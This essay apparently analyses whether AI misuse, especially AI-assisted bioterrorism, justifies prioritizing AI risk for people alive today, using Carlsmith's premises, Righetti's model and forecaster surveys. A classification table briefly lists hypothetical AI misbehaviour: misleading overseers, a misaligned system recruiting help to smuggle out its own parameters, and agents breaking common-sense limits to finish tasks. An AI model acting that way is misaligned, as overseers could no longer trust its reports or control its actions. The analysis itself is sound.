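# Does AI misuse before transformative AI justify prioritizing AI risk for the sake of people alive today?

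## The argument and what it counts as misuse

The near-termist case for reducing risk from artificial intelligence (AI) counts only benefits to the present generation, meaning everyone now alive. Longtermism, by contrast, holds that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. A longtermist who fears that AI could end humanity therefore also counts the loss of every later generation.

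The usual near-termist case for prioritizing AI risk depends on two forecasts. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive while most people alive today are still living. The second is that it will carry a high risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Another version of the case starts from misuse, which is harm that people intentionally use AI to cause, for instance by preparing a biological attack or breaking into a power grid's control systems. AI systems weaker than transformative AI, including some that already exist, might be capable enough to be misused in these ways.

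People are interested in near-termist arguments partly because they might be more persuasive. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, argued that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so appeals to the far future will not persuade them. Herd also described conversations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. People who began by saying that AGI would not kill anyone often turned out to believe that it would not arrive in their lifetimes. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a near-termist case that depends on AGI arriving soon will not persuade much of its intended audience.

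### The 2022 calculation

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer put numbers on the usual case in *My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. The writer complained that newcomers who are introduced to AI safety as a longtermist cause get caught up in disputes about whether future people matter, when a few empirical beliefs would give them reason enough to care about AI safety.

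The writer, a 23-year-old man in the United Kingdom, calculated his chance of dying within thirty years. For AI, he took a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of the probability that AGI arrives in each year, multiplied those probabilities by a 7.9% risk of catastrophe once AGI exists, and got a total of 3.7% by 2052. This implies a chance of about 47% that AGI arrives by then (3.7% divided by 7.9%). For everything else, which he labelled natural causes, he used British actuarial tables and got 5.3%. Dividing 3.7 by the total of 9.0 gives his main result, a 41% chance that AI is the cause if he dies in that period. No other single cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, which explains the title.

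The 7.9% comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that splits the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave 65% to the first, that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Each later premise assumes the ones before it:

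- People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
- Building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

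The probabilities of all six premises multiply to about 5%. The LessWrong writer had his own forecast of when AGI would come, so he dropped the first premise and multiplied the other five, which gives about 7.9%: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079.

These figures are uncertain. Carlsmith found that the 5% could range from about 1% to 40% with low-end and high-end guesses for the premises, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. If the first premise stays at 65%, that revision raises the risk given such systems to above 15% and the young man's 3.7% to above 7%. The two authors also count different things. Carlsmith's catastrophe is humanity's loss of control over its future, which need not kill everyone, so 3.7% is the young man's chance of living to see that catastrophe. It is his chance of dying from it only if we also assume that people do not survive it.

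Readers raised several objections in the comments. One pointed out that the spreadsheet adjusted the natural-cause figures for the chance of already being dead, but not the AI figures. Correcting this lowered the ratio only a little. The same reader made a more serious objection, that the 41% should not motivate anybody. Young people who die are unusually likely to die in the ways that kill the young, so a similar calculation would make being hit by a bus look alarming beside Alzheimer's disease, but that would be no reason to worry more about buses. The ratio makes sense as a guide to action only for someone who places no value on his life after 2052. The writer largely agreed and added that one person's work hardly changes his own odds, but replied that an early death takes away more years than a late one. He also accepted that the comparison had treated pandemics, nuclear war and other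 catastrophes as negligible, which is a large omission when the question is who dies rather than whether humanity survives.

Other commenters pointed out that people who survive the arrival of AGI might live far longer than actuarial tables predict. If so, a fatal catastrophe would take more years of life from people alive today than those tables imply. But delaying AGI would also mean that some people die of old age before they can benefit from it. This matters more to a near-termist than to a longtermist, who can accept a delay of a generation or two.

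The bus objection refutes the 41% figure but not the 3.7% figure. For deciding where money should go, a more useful quantity is expected deaths, which is the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome weighted by that outcome's probability. As a crude estimate, 3.7% of eight billion people is about 300 million expected deaths. That overstates the toll, since many older people will have died of something else by then, but it explains why the near-termist case can look strong even without counting future generations.

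The 3.7% is the product of two numbers, the chance that AGI comes in time and the chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong. If the first is 10% instead of 47%, the result falls to 0.8%. If the first stays at 47% but the second is 1% instead of 7.9%, the result is about 0.5%, and with both changes it is 0.1%. Later dates weaken the near-termist case more than the longtermist one. A longtermist would consider a catastrophe in 2100 nearly as bad as one in 2040, but by 2100 the 23-year-old of 2022 would be over a hundred, and most of the people the near-termist set out to protect would already be dead. Forecasts have moved towards earlier dates since the post appeared. According to a summary of a 2026 podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra now expects AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s. Someone who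 doubts such forecasts, or who thinks that developers will keep AI systems under control, still has little reason to accept the usual case.

### The premises of the misuse version

Carlsmith's total leaves out, as a footnote in the report explains, scenarios in which AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways. Whatever deaths misuse might cause therefore come on top of the 3.7%, and an argument can start from them alone:

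1. AI systems that exist now, or will exist within a few years, raise the yearly risk of attacks that kill large numbers of people.
2. Such attacks would kill many people who are alive today.
3. Spending can prevent some of these deaths.
4. It can do so at a cost per life saved (spending divided by the expected deaths it prevents) that competes with other ways of saving lives.
5. None of this requires transformative AI or misalignment.

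So people who care only about the present generation have reason to prioritize reducing AI risk.

The first three premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, because bed nets or vaccines might save more lives for the same money, in which case a near-termist should buy those instead. The argument therefore needs premise 4, which claims much more than that AI misuse is dangerous. Premise 5 adds no deaths to the total, but it makes the argument independent of the two forecasts that the 2022 calculation needed. It also means that the argument relies on harms that would occur sooner.

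The conclusion is also worded more broadly than the premises support. "AI risk" covers misalignment as well as misuse, and a premise about attackers does not by itself support research on keeping AI systems' aims in line with their developers'. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, even argue that many current techniques for aligning AI, and foreseeable improvements on them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is also a better tool for a murderous user. Their paper concerns AGI, so it does not establish anything about the weaker systems in premise 1. But it does show that misuse can happen without misalignment, and that reducing one danger does not necessarily reduce the other.

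How much the premises claim depends on four choices of scope.

### Where "short of transformative" ends

If the misuse argument implicitly relied on transformative AI, it would be open to every doubt about when such AI will arrive. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives the term's most influential definition, which is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left much to judgment and added three more concrete tests. AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition, or if it could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of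 all wages in 2016. The third test covers AI-centred technologies, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that become the main driver of the transition. Even so, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it.

Other authors define transformative AI differently. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defines it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels of change. Nuclear weapons transformed a narrow but important domain, electricity transformed daily life across many sectors, and only the agricultural and industrial revolutions altered the nature of civilization. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI "radically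 transformative" if it causes change on that last level. The choice of definition matters for premise 5. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) suggests that generative AI could already be starting to count as transformative on their scale, in which case the period before transformative AI would already be over. This report uses Karnofsky's definition, which requires a change at least as large as the industrial revolution.

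Growth rates may not offer a cleaner test, because economists disagree about how fast growth would have to be today to match the industrial revolution. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, notes that British income per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1% a year from 1850 to 1913, a fifteenfold acceleration. Some people infer that AI could multiply today's growth by ten or more. Clancy objects that growth used to vary so much that years at ten times the long-run average were fairly common, which is no longer true. Relative to normal year-to-year variation, a comparable acceleration would bring growth in today's richest economies to only about 2.8% a year.

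Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths to 2030. They describe AI's effects as transformative in the most extreme one, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) compares that rate to the growth that turned China from a poor agricultural society into a high-technology economy over a quarter of a century. There is much room to disagree about whether growth between 2.8% and 15% counts as transformative, so a growth figure alone cannot settle where transformative AI begins.

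The argument requires a judgment about whether AI is already transformative in late 2026, but not an exact boundary. AI's capabilities have advanced further than its effects on the economy. An OpenAI model has refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable expectation. Little effect was visible in the economy at the end of 2025. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that US labor productivity grew 0.2% over the year, after removing the effect of working people and machines harder.

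That figure predates the strongest current models, but tests of those models support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them for the research organization Epoch AI, using tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but if the best models fall short of an ordinary colleague, AI has not yet replaced most human work.

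Transformative AI is therefore best defined by its effect on the world rather than its skill at any one task. A model that could talk a novice through dangerous laboratory work, or find flaws in a water plant's software, would not be transformative as long as the economy still ran mainly on human labor. But an attack that killed a billion people would itself change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so the AI behind it would count as transformative. The test has to exclude the destruction that attackers cause, or premise 5 would defeat itself.

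### Misuse, accidents and AI systems acting on their own

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the dangers of AI into four kinds, partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and a mistake occurs when it causes harm without realizing it. Structural risk covers the remaining harms, which arise when many people, organizations and AI systems interact, and which changing any one of them would not have prevented.

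Defining misuse as use against the developer's wishes is slightly too narrow for this argument, because it excludes a government that builds a model to design weapons and then uses those weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes states and corporations among those who misuse AI, and defining misuse as harm that people intend and use AI to cause also covers them. The paper treats accidents as an amplifier of every other risk rather than a separate category. That suits a survey of AI's dangers, but a count of deaths needs a rule for classifying each case.

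| Case | Who means to do harm | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A small group uses a chatbot's advice to grow and release a pathogen | The group | Misuse |
| A criminal sets an AI agent on one hospital's network and the damage spreads across a region | The criminal, on a smaller scale | Misuse, with a caution |
| A vaccine laboratory follows faulty AI advice and a virus escapes | Nobody | Accident |
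| An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that it needs maintenance | Nobody | Accident |
| An AI system gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong | The AI system | Misalignment |
| A misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own parameters | Both | Outside the argument |

AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, make it harder to separate misuse from misalignment. The smuggling case, which Shah and colleagues give as a mixture of the two, has a human villain but could not happen without a misaligned system, so premise 5 rules it out. The hospital case is harder to classify. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on ways the arrival of AGI could go badly, describes current models as prone to "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may break common-sense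 limits to finish a task but do not pursue hidden goals of their own. An attacker's agent with that fault might do far more damage than the attacker asked for. A strict count of deaths from misuse would include only those that an obedient agent would have caused.

Accidents can kill living people just as attacks can, and a near-termist may have good reason to prevent them. They are not counted here because the evidence about attackers' abilities and motives does not apply to them. The same essay lists mass surveillance and the concentration of power in a few hands separately from catastrophic misuse. Those harms are also not counted where they do not kill, since the argument measures benefits in lives.

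### Why only the added risk counts

People attempted mass murder before chatbots existed and would keep attempting it without them, so only the risk that AI adds counts toward premise 1. The baseline risk is the yearly risk of an attack if AI gave attackers no help. The added risk is the yearly risk with AI minus that baseline.

Uplift is how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success compared with other tools, such as web search. It describes a single attempt, while added risk also depends on how many people try. Suppose, for illustration, that someone attempts a large biological attack once every ten years and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The baseline risk is then 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2% a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the yearly risk is 0.4% and the added risk is 0.2 percentage points. If the prospect of help also doubles the number of people who try, the yearly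 risk is 0.8% and the added risk is 0.6 points. An experiment that measured only uplift would miss two thirds of that increase.

Suppose each successful attack kills a million people. Expected deaths come to 8,000 a year, of which 2,000 would have occurred even without AI. Flawless safeguards on AI systems could prevent only the other 6,000, so crediting them with all 8,000 would overstate their value by a third. The July 2026 essay also recommends defenses that work against the whole risk, namely early detection of viruses, rapid vaccine development and better protective equipment, and notes that these help against natural pandemics as well. That is a point in their favor, but much of the reason to pay for them would remain if AI had never existed, and that part does not support the misuse argument.

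AI can also add little risk, or reduce it. The essay concludes that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and gives even small organizations round-the-clock protection, though attackers may gain at first if they adopt AI sooner. Its conclusion about biological weapons is less certain. Chemical, nuclear and radiological attackers have to obtain materials, make a weapon and deliver it undetected, and AI advice removes few of those obstacles. Biological weapons may be the exception, because more people can get the materials and equipment, and lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle.

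AI companies also cannot prevent all of the added risk. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it where its developer cannot monitor its use. The essay argues that as such models improve, refusals to answer dangerous questions mainly provide time to build other defenses.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Carlsmith sets the threshold for a high-impact failure at $1 trillion. Shah and colleagues give no figure, but write of harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole.

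For the near-termist argument, a suitable threshold for a catastrophe is an attack that kills at least 100,000 people. No terrorist has come near that number, so the definition still covers only events outside ordinary experience, but it includes epidemics far smaller than the worst in history. A much higher threshold makes sense to longtermists because, for them, the greatest loss lies in events that humanity never recovers from. That reason doesn't apply to near-termists, who consider ten attacks that each kill a million people as bad as one that kills ten million. A threshold of 800 million deaths would exclude even a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

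The threshold is only a label, so smaller attacks still count toward the total at their actual size. They can matter if they are frequent enough. Ten attacks a year that kill 100 people each cause 1,000 deaths a year, the same average as one attack a century that kills 100,000.

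## Estimating deaths from AI-assisted epidemics

Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) cites a review that found nine deaths from such attacks between 1970 and 2019. Five of the nine died in 2001, after someone posted anthrax letters in the United States. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (Olvera) counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. No one died when other attackers spread salmonella to sway a local election, released fruit flies to damage Californian crops or twice tried to use letters containing ricin, a plant toxin.

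States have killed more people with biological weapons than terrorists have. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts only one use of biological weapons in the twentieth century as having killed at least 1,000 people, which was Japan's use of them against China in the Second World War. Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but failed several times to make biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin instead. No terrorist has yet successfully used a disease that spreads from person to person.

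Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who gave two main reasons for this. Biological weapons are hard to make, and they are bad weapons for nearly every purpose. Attackers cannot time or aim a virus, and vaccinating their own side beforehand would give the plan away. Bombs, guns, chemicals and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI makes these other weapons easier to use too, so it does not yet change which weapon a calculating attacker would choose.

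This explains the behavior of people with political aims better than that of someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which would not spread back to their own supporters. A lone attacker has fewer allies to protect, and members of some online communities have welcomed the idea of a virus that reduces the human population. Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that the motive is exceptionally rare, though several thought a serious attempt could happen once in a generation.

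No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, but that is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 0.15% a year, there would be a 93% chance of seeing no such attack in fifty years. At 1% a year the chance would still be 61%, and at 5% it would be about 8%. A risk of several percent a year is therefore implausible, but we can't tell from this record whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or 1%.

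It is a better guide to smaller attacks. Righetti doubts that attackers using agents that do not spread between people could keep up even ten attacks a year that each kill 100 people, because society would probably respond after the first few. A very large anthrax attack is the exception. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that such an attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, but Righetti thinks it would take a group with considerable resources. Nearly all the expected deaths from attacks by individuals come from epidemics.

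### A model of attacks by individuals

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, built a model to estimate this risk. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organization, releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to improve their chances. Since the model leaves out states, larger groups and anthrax, he suggests treating its results as something like a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at a given level of capability.

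The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with enough education and money to make an attempt
- the share of them who could produce a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
- the share who would try in any given year
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- the number of people whom the epidemic kills.

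The headcount is based on the best data. Righetti extrapolated from American figures on degrees and wealth to the rest of the world. He estimated that 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and 200 million others could afford an attempt.

Experts disagree sharply about how much skill it takes to reproduce a virus in the laboratory. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage it with online resources. He settled on success rates of 20% for the biologists, 1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These rates depend heavily on persistence. He estimated that of the people who put in one month of work, only about a third would continue to three months and 8%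 to a year. Yet in the forecasts he drew on, people who worked for at least a year accounted for 63% of the successes among STEM graduates. To make much difference, AI would have to help novices succeed within a few months, before most of them give up.

Someone who can produce a virus under ideal conditions may still fail to get materials, escape detection or release it effectively. Righetti's figures for this step are 65% for the biologists and 26% for everyone else. In his summary table he labels them as the share who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but this must be a mistake. It would mean that biologists fail more often than novices, whereas he argues that they have more convincing cover. It would also mean that about 230,000 people could carry out an attack, when he reports 89,000. In the detailed table for this parameter he calls the same figures success rates, and multiplying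 them through on that reading gives 97,500 people, close to his result. (He mentions a rate of 50% for novices at one point, but 26% fits his totals better.)

Willingness to attack is much harder to estimate. Known cases of people seeking biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million STEM graduates. Righetti also used the rate of plots to assassinate American presidents as a comparison, which suggests about 0.1. He chose 0.3 per million for the biologists (90% range 0.03 to 3), 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for others. Public records probably miss many attempts. They show only about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use ricin.

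Righetti estimates that a released virus would have about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that some known virus could cause one today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then takes off, and rounds up the resulting 16%. Based on natural pandemics, he expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people if one starts, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

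### What changes if AI crosses two thresholds

Righetti then asks how the result would change if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomized trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can produce a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, graduates use AI to write attack plans, and a panel appointed by the US national security community rates the plans satisfactory, or 7 on a 9-point scale. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

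The table shows his central figures, with the baseline before each arrow and the AI scenario after it. The rows on capable people and yearly attempts come from multiplying the figures above them.

| | Biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could produce a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
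| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People capable of an attack | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a capable attempt each year | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.03% → 1.04% |

The last row adds up to a 0.77% chance of a capable attempt each year without AI and 5.6% with it. One in five of these attempts causes an epidemic, so the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.1%. Righetti got almost the same answer from a simulation that repeatedly drew each quantity at random from its range. The simulation gave a yearly risk of 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%).

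Only the increase for STEM graduates follows directly from the laboratory test. Righetti assumes that AI powerful enough to help these graduates would also double the biologists' success rate and help the remaining group. He leaves the figures for practical obstacles unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help people plan, but those who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less capable on average than those who would succeed without it.

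Nearly half of the added risk comes from the assumption that STEM graduates and others would be twice as willing to try once they knew AI could help them. Without that assumption, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The assumption is plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at, but laboratory trials cannot test it. One of Righetti's reviewers considered raising the figure but decided that would be too speculative.

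AI would also change who the likely attackers are. Biologists account for three quarters of the baseline risk but only a fifth of the risk with AI. This makes the estimate of added risk less sensitive to whether scientists are more or less prone to this kind of violence than other people, which the reviewers disagreed about. If biologists were no more willing to attack than STEM graduates, the baseline risk would fall by two thirds, to 0.05%, but AI would still add about 0.9 percentage points.

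In a more dangerous scenario, AI or other technology also helps attackers identify a virus likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti raises the chance that an attack causes an epidemic to 30% and the deaths from such an epidemic to 10 million, with a range from 100,000 to 100 million. The yearly risk rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but yearly deaths rise to 52,000, with a 90% range from 4,000 to 985,000. Almost all the increase in deaths comes from larger epidemics.

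### From risk to expected deaths

Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year in the baseline (90% range: 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with AI that has crossed the first two thresholds (1,200 to 305,000). Simple multiplication gives higher numbers. A 0.15% annual risk of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to about 3,800 deaths a year, and a 1.05% risk to about 26,000.

The figures differ because Righetti calls his results expected deaths but reports medians. Half of his simulation's results lie above 14,000, but the 2.5 million looks like a mean. Assume the number of deaths follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number by ten). If 90% of the probability lies between 100,000 and 10 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying the 1.05% risk by the median gives 10,500 deaths a year, which is much closer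 to the 14,000 that Righetti reports.

The difference matters because expected deaths are a mean, and rare disasters can dominate a mean while hardly affecting the median. Righetti gave his reviewers an example in which an attack has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. These outcomes contribute 5,000, 40,000 and 1 million expected deaths, for a total of about 1.05 million. (Righetti gives 1.4 million, apparently a slip.) The worst outcome accounts for 96% of the total despite its 10% probability.

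We can roughly estimate the means from Righetti's ranges. If his yearly death figures also follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is about four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year. Subtracting the medians instead gives 12,000, and multiplying the central risks by 2.5 million gives 22,500.

The highest of these figures is the right kind for calculating the cost per life saved, but it is the least reliable because it depends on the most extreme results. Most of the studies and forecasts that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces that average to 400,000 to 1.1 million. Forecasters, and biosecurity experts in particular, thought human-caused epidemics that large were far less likely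 than the history of natural ones implies. If they are right, the mean is closer to the median than the reconstruction suggests.

Even the highest estimate, an extra 50,000 deaths a year, is far smaller than the toll in the usual near-termist case. It comes to 1.5 million deaths over thirty years, while the 2022 calculation implied about 300 million expected deaths from AGI by 2052. Lone attackers are only one part of the misuse argument, but the deaths they might cause are too few to replace those in the usual case. Righetti thinks the risk would warrant targeted safeguards, and that policymakers should weigh it against other priorities such as natural pandemics and global health.

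### How far other forecasters agree

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to read a draft and make their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the AI scenario (90% range 0.1% to 3.3%), and their median estimate of annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 (range 550 to 250,000). The specialists alone expected a smaller increase in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000, but their figure for the virus-discovery scenario, 68,000, was higher than Righetti's.

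This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers could see Righetti's reasoning when they chose their numbers, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Even so, some of their individual ranges did not overlap. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people believe.

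Olvera found even greater disagreement about how many people could carry out such an attack. She reports two specialists' estimates of how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organization RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many counting the private sector. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how difficult one stage of the laboratory work is and whether anyone would notice unauthorized work.

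Righetti's model implies about 5,600 capable biologists in the United States, a little below Sharkey's range and about a hundred times Montague's figure. The comparison is rough, because Olvera's specialists counted people with access to existing laboratories. But if Montague is right, very few people could attempt an attack today, and the baseline risk is much lower than Righetti thinks. The effect on the added risk is less clear, because a difficult laboratory stage keeps attackers out only as long as AI cannot help them through it.

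A larger survey avoided the problem of showing participants Righetti's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. The experts also thought safeguards could reverse most of the increase.

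Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025. The experts had underestimated AI's progress, at least on written questions about laboratory work.

The yearly risk may now be lower than 1.5%. The experts gave that figure for a situation in which AI had passed the test, which most of them thought was years away. In imagining that it happened unexpectedly early, they may also have imagined rapid progress in everything else that could help an attacker, and so given a higher risk than the test result alone would justify. Passing the test may also have required less than they assumed, since AI can answer hard questions about experiments without enabling a novice to carry them out.

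A follow-up survey supports this caution. Some months after o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The survey used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

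Participants then learned the result of a laboratory trial in which AI models from mid-2025 had not measurably helped novices. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. Superforecasters had predicted the trial better than experts, and virologists did worst, but the groups were too small to measure the differences precisely. When Parry and colleagues asked everyone to suppose that a later trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' success, the median forecast rose to 0.7%.

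The table compares the estimates. The last column puts them on the same scale, assuming that each epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

| Source | Event | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk if AI crosses the threshold | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attack that kills over 10,000 people | 0.15% | 1.05% | 22,500 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Lone attack that kills over 10,000 people | 0.1% | 0.6% | 12,500 |
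| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people | 0.3% | 1.5% | 30,000 |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | 10,000 |

The closeness of these figures is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Righetti used the institute's 2025 survey to help set several of his parameters, so the first three rows partly reflect the same opinions. The last two rows also count accidental releases from laboratories, which are not misuse, and attacks by states and large groups, which Righetti leaves out. Righetti and the two surveys each used a different threshold. Still, the estimates suggest that informed people would expect AI to add roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a deadly epidemic if it gave attackers substantial practical help.

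### Extinction forecasts and Thorstad's criticism

People who worry about human extinction have given much higher estimates. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 30. A near-termist who accepted that figure would need little further argument for prioritizing AI risk. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the risk would amount to about 2.7 million expected deaths a year, nearly 200 times Righetti's 14,000.

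The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated catastrophic risks. Williams reports that biorisk experts gave a median chance of 1% that pathogens, whether engineered or natural, would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.012%, more than 80 times lower. The two groups' estimates were much closer for the risk of natural pathogens killing at least a tenth of humanity. Williams reports a superforecaster median of 1% for that risk, slightly higher than the biorisk experts' 0.85%.

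Neither group is clearly more reliable on extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. The organizers recruited some of the experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than biosecurity experts in general. The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers to questions about laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Either the experts' high estimates of extinction are inconsistent with their views on how it would happen, or they had in mind routes to disaster the tournament did not ask about.

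The disagreement matters for a near-termist because even a tiny chance of extinction adds many expected deaths. A 0.012% chance of losing eight billion people by 2100 comes to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, close to Righetti's median for lone attackers with AI. This figure is too high for the misuse argument because it includes natural diseases, and because an extinction late in the century would mostly kill people who have not yet been born. Still, sceptical forecasts of extinction do not by themselves make the expected deaths negligible.

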